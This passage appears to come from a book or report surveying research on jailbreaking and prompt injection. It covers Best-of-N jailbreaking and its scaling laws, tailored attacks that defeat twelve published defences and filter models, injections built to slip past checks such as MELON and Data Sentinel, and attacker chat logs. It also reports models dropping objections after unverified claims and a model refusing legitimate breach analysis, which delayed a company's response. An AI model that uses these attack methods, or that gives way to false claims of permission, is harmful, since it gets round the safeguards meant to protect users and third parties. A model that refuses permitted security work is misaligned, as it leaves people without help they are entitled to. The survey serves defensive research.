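Redwood Research later decided that its first account had been too positive. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, it suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors reused the same simple tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to find new tricks. After the study, a researcher needed about 40 minutes with the tool to get a graphic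 description of a death past the classifier.

This looks like the problem with KataGo, but the classifier was also a small model that couldn't learn its adversarial examples properly, and a larger one might have done better. KataGo did learn the attacks it was shown.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) automated the attacker by training an attacking and a defending language model against each other, then tested the defender with other adaptive attacks. The success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR, which produces readable prompts, and from 61.6% to 25.3% for GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that is often gibberish. The training was aimed mainly at readable prompts, so here too the defence was strongest against the kind of attack it was mainly trained on.

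*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches automatically for prompt injections, argues against relying on retraining. If a developer trains a detector on the injections the benchmark finds, the attacker can run the search again on the new detector, and so "always moves last". The attacker did move last against every frozen version of KataGo. Outside an experiment, the owner can also respond, so the attacker keeps the advantage only until the next update. Wu's update in February 2024 had almost stopped both known attacks by May. That is quick enough for a board game but would be slow for a system that guards something dangerous.

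## Language models against thousands of random prompt changes

Beating KataGo took days of training, and getting past the story filter took a person about half an hour. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on language models that needs neither training nor skill. The attacker keeps resending a harmful request with random changes, thousands of times if necessary, until the model gives a harmful answer.

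### How Best-of-N jailbreaking works

For each request, a program scrambles some letters, switches the case of some and alters some characters, but keeps the text readable. It sends the changed request to the target model, and a second model judges whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the program makes new random changes to the original request. Best-of-N doesn't use earlier attempts to guide later ones, whereas EvadeML produced new PDF files from its best earlier ones. N is the number of changed versions, or samples, that the attacker may try for each request.

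Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 randomly changed versions of each. They checked by hand every answer that the judge flagged, and counted an answer as harmful even if it was incomplete. The attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without changes, worked for only one request (0.6%) on Sonnet and none on Gemini.

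Many requests needed far fewer samples. With 100 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. Similar random changes to images or audio recordings of the request also worked.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. To find out how much the changes added, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 500 times. On Gemini 1.5 Pro this broke about 7% of requests, compared with 24% for 500 changed versions. On Sonnet and GPT-4o, the changes raised success from about 19% to 68% on one model and from 2.5% to 56% on the other. (The paper gives the 68% to Sonnet, but its results at 100 and 10,000 samples suggest that it swapped the two models.)

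When the researchers resent successful prompts 100 times, the prompts produced harmful answers about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Sonnet. They found no pattern in which changes worked. Blocking one reported prompt therefore achieves little, because the attacker can soon find another. But a prompt that works only sometimes, and for only one request, is much less useful to other people than a universal jailbreak.

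Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will wrongly flag an answer as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, a small older model, 100 times each. A test that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as broken. A language model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 25. When each request was sent only once, neither test counted any as broken, so even by the stricter test a single refusal was poor evidence of safety.

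### Why success slows down

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly follow the law

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is about equal to the share of requests still unbroken. The law then means that this share shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold.

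The two Sonnet figures are enough to estimate b. At 100 samples −log(0.41) = 0.892, and at 10,000 samples −log(0.78) = 0.248. Dividing one by the other removes a:

0.892 / 0.248 = (10,000 / 100)^b = 100^b,

so 100^b is about 3.6 and b is about 0.28. This is a slow improvement for the attacker. On the same law, breaking 99% of the requests would take about a billion samples each.

About 35 of the 159 requests survived 10,000 samples. If every request were equally hard, the attack would be much faster. The 41% success rate after 100 samples would imply 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.41, where p is the chance that one sample succeeds, so p would be 0.53%. The attacker would then break 78% of the requests after about 290 samples, 99.5% after 1,000, and almost certainly all of them after 10,000.

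This happens because some requests are far harder than others. For example, one sample might succeed with probability 1 in 20 for 40% of the requests, 1 in 2,000 for another 40%, and 1 in 200,000 for the remaining 20%.

| Samples per request | All requests equally hard | Three levels of difficulty | Law fitted to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 56% | 62% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 81% | 78% |

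The first hundred samples succeed on nearly all the easy requests, and most of the later ones are tried on requests where they rarely succeed. The pattern is similar for common and rare bugs in Anderson's model.

Because some requests are harder to break than others, the success rate of single attempts is also a poor guide to how many requests repeated attempts will break. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences on the small open model Gemma 2 9B. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%. If all requests were equally hard, 100 attempts at each would break 18% of them against the first defence and 99% against the second, but the actual figures were 12% and 10%. The second defence let through many more attempts, but mostly on the same few requests.

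The number of samples an attack needs seems to depend largely on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by this number for each model, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. This helps a defender only if the hard requests are also the dangerous ones. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can get one from an easy request.

### The dispute over very large budgets

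Testing with millions of samples is expensive, so researchers want to predict the results from smaller tests. In 2026 they disagreed about the shape of the curve relating results to the number of samples.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), where α is a constant. A request usually survives N samples only if its p is below about 1/N, and the share of requests with such a small p is proportional to N^(−α). The success rate is therefore

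ASR ≈ 1 − C N^(−α),

where C is another constant. This is a power law in the share of unbroken requests, and for large N it is almost the same as the earlier law.

Feng and colleagues used 100 samples per request to predict attack success at 1,000 samples, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 samples as having no chance of success.

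Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a faster curve under stronger attacks. They sampled many answers to each request, with and without extra text that an optimiser had written to weaken refusals. Without that text, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power law. With it, on a weaker model, the share fell roughly as

C N^(−ν) e^(−μN),

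where ν plays the part of α and e^(−μ) is the chance of a safe answer to the safest request. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest request produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, the exponential factor takes over, and after 10,000 attempts at most about 0.005% of requests survive. Llama 3.2 3B showed this crossover from a power law to exponential behaviour, but a stronger GPT model kept to the power law even under attack.

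In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both descriptions. In Biroli's model, one sample succeeds with probability e^(−E), where the barrier E follows a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than Feng and colleagues assume, so the exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N instead of staying fixed. Biroli measured a rise from 0.1 at two samples to above 2 at several hundred. Ten times as many samples reduce the unbroken share by about a fifth when the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% when it is 2.

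Biroli explains the exponential crossover as an effect of small test sets. Once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve depends only on the chance that this last request resists all N samples, (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. The example with three levels of difficulty follows the same pattern. It stays close to the fitted law up to 100,000 samples, where both give 88%, but at a million samples it reaches 99.9% while the law gives only 93%. To check the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets from 400 requests. The exponential part began later in the larger subsets, as expected if test set size causes it.

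Fitting each formula to Sonnet's two results gives these forecasts:

| Samples per request | Hughes and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Biroli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000,000 | 98% | 97% | 99.7% |

Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the differences between the columns matter more than the exact values. At 100 million samples, about five of the 159 requests would remain unbroken under Feng and colleagues' formula, and probably none under Biroli's. Halder and colleagues would expect a power law here, because Best-of-N adds no optimised text. If a stronger attack raised μ above zero, it would break every request in far fewer samples.

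The evidence favours a drifting exponent. Biroli fitted the competing formulas to results from up to 100 samples, then used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 samples. Biroli's formula was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and Feng and colleagues' by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The errors in the earlier papers also support a drifting exponent. Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated attack success on the models that proved easiest to break, and nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve main forecasts were too low, while only two were too high.

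However, Biroli tested only open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing characters. The main judge was also inaccurate. In a sample Biroli checked by hand, only 14% of the answers the judge had flagged on one model were harmful. The predictions still held with a stricter judge, which was right 79% of the time.

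Biroli's explanation doesn't settle the disagreement with Halder and colleagues either. Biroli used random noise, and Biroli's model does not cover attacks that search for effective text. A strong attack could leave no request close to perfectly safe, as Halder and colleagues propose. But a small test set would produce an exponential tail even if some requests were close to perfectly safe, so telling the two explanations apart requires many more requests.

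### How newer models fare

Best-of-N still works on many models that lack strong safeguards. Feng and colleagues report that with 1,000 samples, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 98% to Llama 3.1 8B. Under a second judge, the rates were 89% and 88%. Zhang and colleagues needed only 100 samples to succeed on 89% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen 2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B.

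Defences can stop most of these attempts. SAGE, which tells the model to judge the request before answering, reduced Zhang and colleagues' figures to 3%, 0% and 0%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that lowered attack success at 7,200 samples from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. The 14% rate on Llama 2 could still rise with more samples.

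The leading models of 2026 resist simple changes much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed transformations, such as ciphers and role-play templates, to 7,826 harmful requests, making 46,956 attempts on each model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 80 attempts (0.17%) and Claude Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

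Franco tried each transformation once per request, so these figures aren't Best-of-N results and don't show how the models would do after thousands of tries. If every request had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts on each would succeed for 82% of requests. If the 80 successes all came from unusually easy requests, that share might stay near 1%. Earlier tests were closer to the second case, but only repeated attempts on these models could show how closely they match it.

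In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate changes for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

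| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on the other two models, which is a good result but doesn't show that none exist. If 0.3% of all random variants worked, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. With 100 million variants, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to do better against the strongest defences.

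### Whether more operators help

Best-of-N uses three simple mutation operators and takes many samples. An attacker can also add operators or combine them. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested this with 12 operators, including translation, rewording, encryption and role-play. They applied each operator to 520 harmful requests, then tried all 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, in which the second operator changes the output of the first. They chose older models whose defences would not block everything.

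| Success rate of single operators | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Best: a fictional scenario | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Second best | 16.3% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| Worst: obfuscation with symbols | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

A pair of changes counted as an improvement only if both were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either change alone. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions. Some of these succeeded much more often than either change alone, but no pair was an improvement against all three models.

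Many combinations failed because the second operator undid the first. If one operator garbles the characters, for example, the next may restore them. Other pairs kept both changes but still did badly, such as those that combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with obfuscation, translation, encryption or rewording, which succeeded only 0.76% of the time on average. Putting a weak operator before the fictional scenario often did better than the weak operator alone, but worse than the fictional scenario alone.

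An attacker can also try the operators one after another instead of combining them in one prompt. If the 12 operators succeeded independently on each request, trying them all would break 64% of the requests on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 46.6% for the fictional scenario alone. The real gain from the 11 weaker operators is probably smaller, because requests that are easy for one operator tend to be easy for the others.

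Combining random changes with a well-chosen second attack can still greatly reduce the number of samples an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of invented conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests. This method alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. With random changes added, it succeeded on 74% within 274 samples, while random changes alone needed about 6,000 samples to reach the same rate.

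How much extra samples help also depends on how much they vary. Feng and colleagues compared random character changes with a model trained to write attack text. On GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the trained model.

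Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B to separate the effect of varying a prompt from the effect of the kind of change made. They compared sending one prompt repeatedly with sending different versions, and requests in ordinary wording with requests re-encoded in another format. They tested SAGE and LlamaGuard 3, a separate classifier that screens requests. The table shows how many of 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts.

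| What the attacker sent | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Different rewordings | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| One re-encoded version, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Different rewordings, all re-encoded | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Re-encoding the request raised the number of requests that got past SAGE from 7 to 67, and varying the wording as well added no clear gain. Against the classifier, varying the wording of the re-encoded request raised the number from 13 to 57, while re-encoding added little once the wording varied. SAGE was therefore the stronger defence against the original Best-of-N changes but much the weaker one against re-encoding. These totals include vague answers, and only 24 of the 67 requests that got past SAGE with repeated re-encoding produced specific, usable help.

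SAGE was vulnerable to repeated attempts partly because the model gives its safety verdict and its answer in a single reply, so each attempt is another chance for the verdict to be wrong. In a second round of tests, removing the randomness from the model's replies reduced SAGE's failures from 59 requests to 16. Without a defence, it reduced failures only from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same input, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it would block.

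Choosing building blocks well can matter more than having many. In FAR.AI's test, the red-teamer used the same 67 building blocks as the random search, but 77% of the red-teamer's variants were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer concentrated on a few effective blocks, while the random search often included ones that did nothing or even made success less likely. The same areas proved weak under both approaches, so expertise made the attacks more efficient but didn't reveal new kinds of weakness.

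A search can also adapt to the target's replies. In Franco's study, a tree search that rewrote its prompts after refusals broke 8.5% of the requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Claude Fable 5. The six fixed transformations together broke at most 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The comparison isn't quite fair because the search made more attempts per request, but most of its successes came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. On the later Claude Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording without feedback broke 7.6% of the requests, almost as many as the tree search's 8.8%. The same method had broken only 0.4% on Fable 5, although Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

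## Twelve published language-model defences under tailored attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, whereas Best-of-N makes the same kinds of random change whatever defence it faces. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

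The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, blamed the original tests. Many developers had tested their defences against a fixed set of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack that they hadn't adapted to the defence. Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned to avoid such tests, when adaptive attacks broke one published defence after another.

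### One loop and four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attack texts.
2. Score: send them to the defended system and measure how close each came to succeeding.
3. Select: keep the most promising.
4. Update: use the results to change the candidates, or the method that produces them.

EvadeML followed much the same loop with PDF files. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

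- **Gradients.** GCG uses gradients to pick changes of wording that should make the harmful answer more likely. The team used it against only one defence, because gradients are an unreliable guide for text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model proposes a text, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each example, and training then adjusts its weights so that high-scoring texts become more likely.
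- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps good attempts of different lengths and kinds, so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early. It can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

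The search needs a graded score for the same reason that EvadeML did, but the attacking model can raise its score without really testing the defence. Against one defence, it learned to do this by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Defences that add instructions

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks such as managing a calendar or sending messages. Some of the material the agent reads contains a prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wants.

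Two of the defences are meant to keep the agent focused on the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The successful texts often presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user asked, in which case reminding the agent of the request doesn't help.

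The 1% figure came from a model that already had another defence built in. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so even a static test would have shown that Spotlighting did little for that model.

A third defence, RPO, adds protective text to the prompt to stop jailbreaks. An optimiser writes this text by testing it against known and automatically generated attacks. An attack using reinforcement learning defeated RPO for 98% of harmful requests, and a gradient-based attack did so for 96%.

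### Training on known attacks

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained models to ignore instructions injected into untrusted material. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the untrusted material contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the model more likely to answer with the recipe and less likely to write an essay on yoga. In 90% of the examples, the injected instruction is at the beginning or end of the material. In the rest, it follows a fake reply that makes it look as if the model has already finished the first task.

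Chen and colleagues reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the same model without the defensive training. Nasr and colleagues used their search to raise the success rate against the trained model to 96%. Their reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, an earlier defence of this type, and for every request against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. Most of the reinforcement-learning attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator, and the models had not learned to reject these imitations in general.

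Meta-SecAlign's developers tested the model with GCG as well as static attacks. Although trained only on simple injections, it resisted GCG better than its predecessor did, but GCG was a weak test. The developers call their work an initial step. The paper on the predecessor, *SecAlign* (2024), had suggested generating new optimised injections at every training step, as adversarial training does for images. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness in the past, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

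They also say that Meta-SecAlign provides "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. It did slow attackers down a little, but successful searches typically needed only 37 queries, compared with 14 for the untrained model, and a script can easily make that many.

### Filter models

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that screen what goes into or comes out of the main model: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against PIGuard.

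Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes. One described a company policy on keeping records. A filter that receives only the note cannot determine whether the company has such a policy, and blocking every note of this kind would also block many genuine ones. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

### Hidden checks

The last two defences rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a second model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, it probably followed instructions in the text instead. The developers reported that Data Sentinel detected almost all attacks, but attacks found through reinforcement learning evaded it every time. These attacks redefined the task without seeming to replace it. A model meant to classify messages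 as positive or negative would instead classify them as spam or normal mail, with over 80% accuracy.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the material. An action that serves the user's original request should not appear in the second run. If the agent takes a similar action in both runs, it is probably following an injected instruction, and MELON stops it. Attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B, but Zhu and colleagues tested only four fixed attack templates.

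Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. With that information, the search found injections that took effect when the agent was working on the user's real task but not when it was asked for a summary, so the two runs no longer matched.

MELON also comes with a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses many neutral requests. Suppose that it compares the original run with n independent neutral runs, and raises an alarm if their average similarity is above a threshold θ. If the expected similarity under attack is μ, and μ is greater than θ, the chance of missing the attack is at most

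e^(−2n(μ−θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, apparently by mistake.) But μ depends on the attack. An injection that stays inactive whenever the user's real task is missing lowers the similarity in all the neutral runs at once. Once μ falls below θ, the guarantee no longer applies, and adding more runs makes MELON more likely to miss the attack.

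### What each defence gained and cost

The table shows results on AgentDojo. The median counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries | Search success on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
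| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the static attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a new defence on that model with the static attack would get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

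PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. Several defences reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger search would break those too, but they didn't run one.

### People against automated search

People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29. The search program succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries each time.

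This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had only one run. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Individual experts and the search were therefore fairly close, and much of the people's advantage came from having so many different attackers, which suggests that Linus's law applies to attackers too.

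The program used already published tricks, such as encodings, other languages and fake system logs, and didn't appear to produce any new kind of attack.

### What the attackers had that real ones may lack

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their results are strong evidence that the defences fail the first standard for keeping pace, that no successful variant exists, but weaker evidence about the second, that attacks take more resources than they are worth. The low query counts suggest that many of the attacks would need few resources, but each query also required computation by the models that wrote and scored the attempts.

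The attackers also got a lot of feedback. Someone who hides an injection in an email may never learn what the recipient's agent did with it, let alone how confident a filter was. An attacker can avoid this problem by practising on a private copy of the filter, but only if the developer has published it.

The team tested the twelve defences on different benchmarks and with different attacks, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. It mostly tested the defences individually. It left out defences that restrict what an agent may do, because its attacks were bound to fail against them in most scenarios.

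### Fifteen attempts against newer models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gave the attacker far fewer attempts. A language model had up to 15 attempts to make another model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a paper because of forged reviews. The attacker could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender had no record of them. The team ran 945 contests over 21 scenarios, using the same three models as attackers and defenders.

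| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped after one attempt. The contrast with later attempts is partly a result of the test's design, because the team adjusted the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. But attack success was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so a longer test would have revealed more failures.

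Attackers did much better when they could see their earlier attempts. In three scenarios, an attacker with this memory won 13 of 36 contests and one without it won none, though both had 15 attempts. Memory also helped the defender. In another test, the attacker won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each time and 31% when the defender remembered the conversation. A real attacker can often keep the defender from remembering by opening a new session.

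Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of attempts. The series worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tests a model with attacks collected from other models may therefore greatly underestimate the danger from attacks made for that model.

Repairs also worked in some scenarios but not others. The team added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none in two scenarios based on false claims of authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in a scenario about protecting a password.

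### Whether stopping ordinary attackers is enough

Most people who misuse a language model don't have a research team or a search program. An October 2025 blog post, *Is 99% Enough?*, argues that at least 99% of users couldn't carry out an optimised attack, so basic defences will stop nearly everyone. It recommends aiming to stop that 99% and putting the remaining effort into detecting successful attacks and responding to them quickly. The 99% figure is a guess, but Nasr and colleagues also think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

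Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make an economic case. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z, when a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust one makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

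z = Ap.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth having only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

When r = 100, the same company could accept a loss of up to 48 points. So the answer depends almost entirely on how common and harmful the attacks are.

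The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested offer a worse trade-off than this, because most attacks still succeed. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate on Gemini by 29 percentage points, but it also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 points. If 1% of tasks involved such an attack, PIGuard would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 120 times as much harm as a failed task.

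Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures outside the model, such as requiring a credit card or security key for access, adding simple hand-written rules, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions. They reviewed eight well-known attacks and concluded that measures like these would have dealt with most of them. However, they left out attacks that didn't use machine learning, which makes their review less relevant to language models, since anyone can attack those in plain English.

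### How real attackers behave

The best evidence on ordinary attackers is *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) by Cisco Talos, a security research group. Talos collected prompt logs that attackers had left behind while using AI coding tools. Most of the attackers used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that attackers usually said they owned the target, or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. The models often accepted this without proof. In one case, a model objected that a mass email campaign resembled phishing, but dropped the objection after the user made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. Other attackers split a job into parts that each looked harmless. Talos found no elaborate encodings or other sophisticated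 tricks.

Some refusals held. A model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another repeatedly resisted someone building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic tool. When one model refused, its user switched to a version without safeguards, which did the work.

The logs support the claim that ordinary attackers don't optimise their prompts, but they also suggest that basic defences often fail to stop these attackers, at least when the attackers ask for help with hacking. Talos could read only logs that careless people had left exposed, and it doesn't report what share of requests the models refused, so nobody can tell from this how close the defences come to 99%.

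Hacking is a hard case because security staff make many of the same requests for good reasons, so stricter refusals would hurt them too. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how a model refused to analyse evidence from a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which delayed the company's response. Since false claims of permission were so common, checking them might achieve more than training the model to be more suspicious. This would fit Raff and colleagues' advice to add controls outside the model.

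A defence that stopped 99% of attackers would still be inadequate where one success could cause an immediate disaster, because even a quick response would come too late. *Is 99% Enough?* accepts that language models may not belong in such settings.

The argument also assumes that skilled attackers keep their methods private, since anyone can reuse a published attack. Jain and colleagues replayed attacks and found that an attack on a particular model often works again, at least until the developer changes something.

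Some targets also attract skilled attackers. Raff and colleagues say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others do need robust models. These suppliers include the developers of the leading language models, who can't assume that their attackers will be ordinary, because the same model may serve a film club and a bank. Raff and colleagues also expect that as other companies improve their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

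## A seven-layer safeguard stack measured for diversity

Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked defences one at a time, but companies usually protect a model with several. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured whether the layers of such a stack fail on different attacks, as simple calculations of layered protection assume. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same question about AI safety methods, since several methods that fail under the same conditions protect no better than one.

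### When a second layer helps

Suppose that one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the two rates simply multiply. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, ρ is positive.

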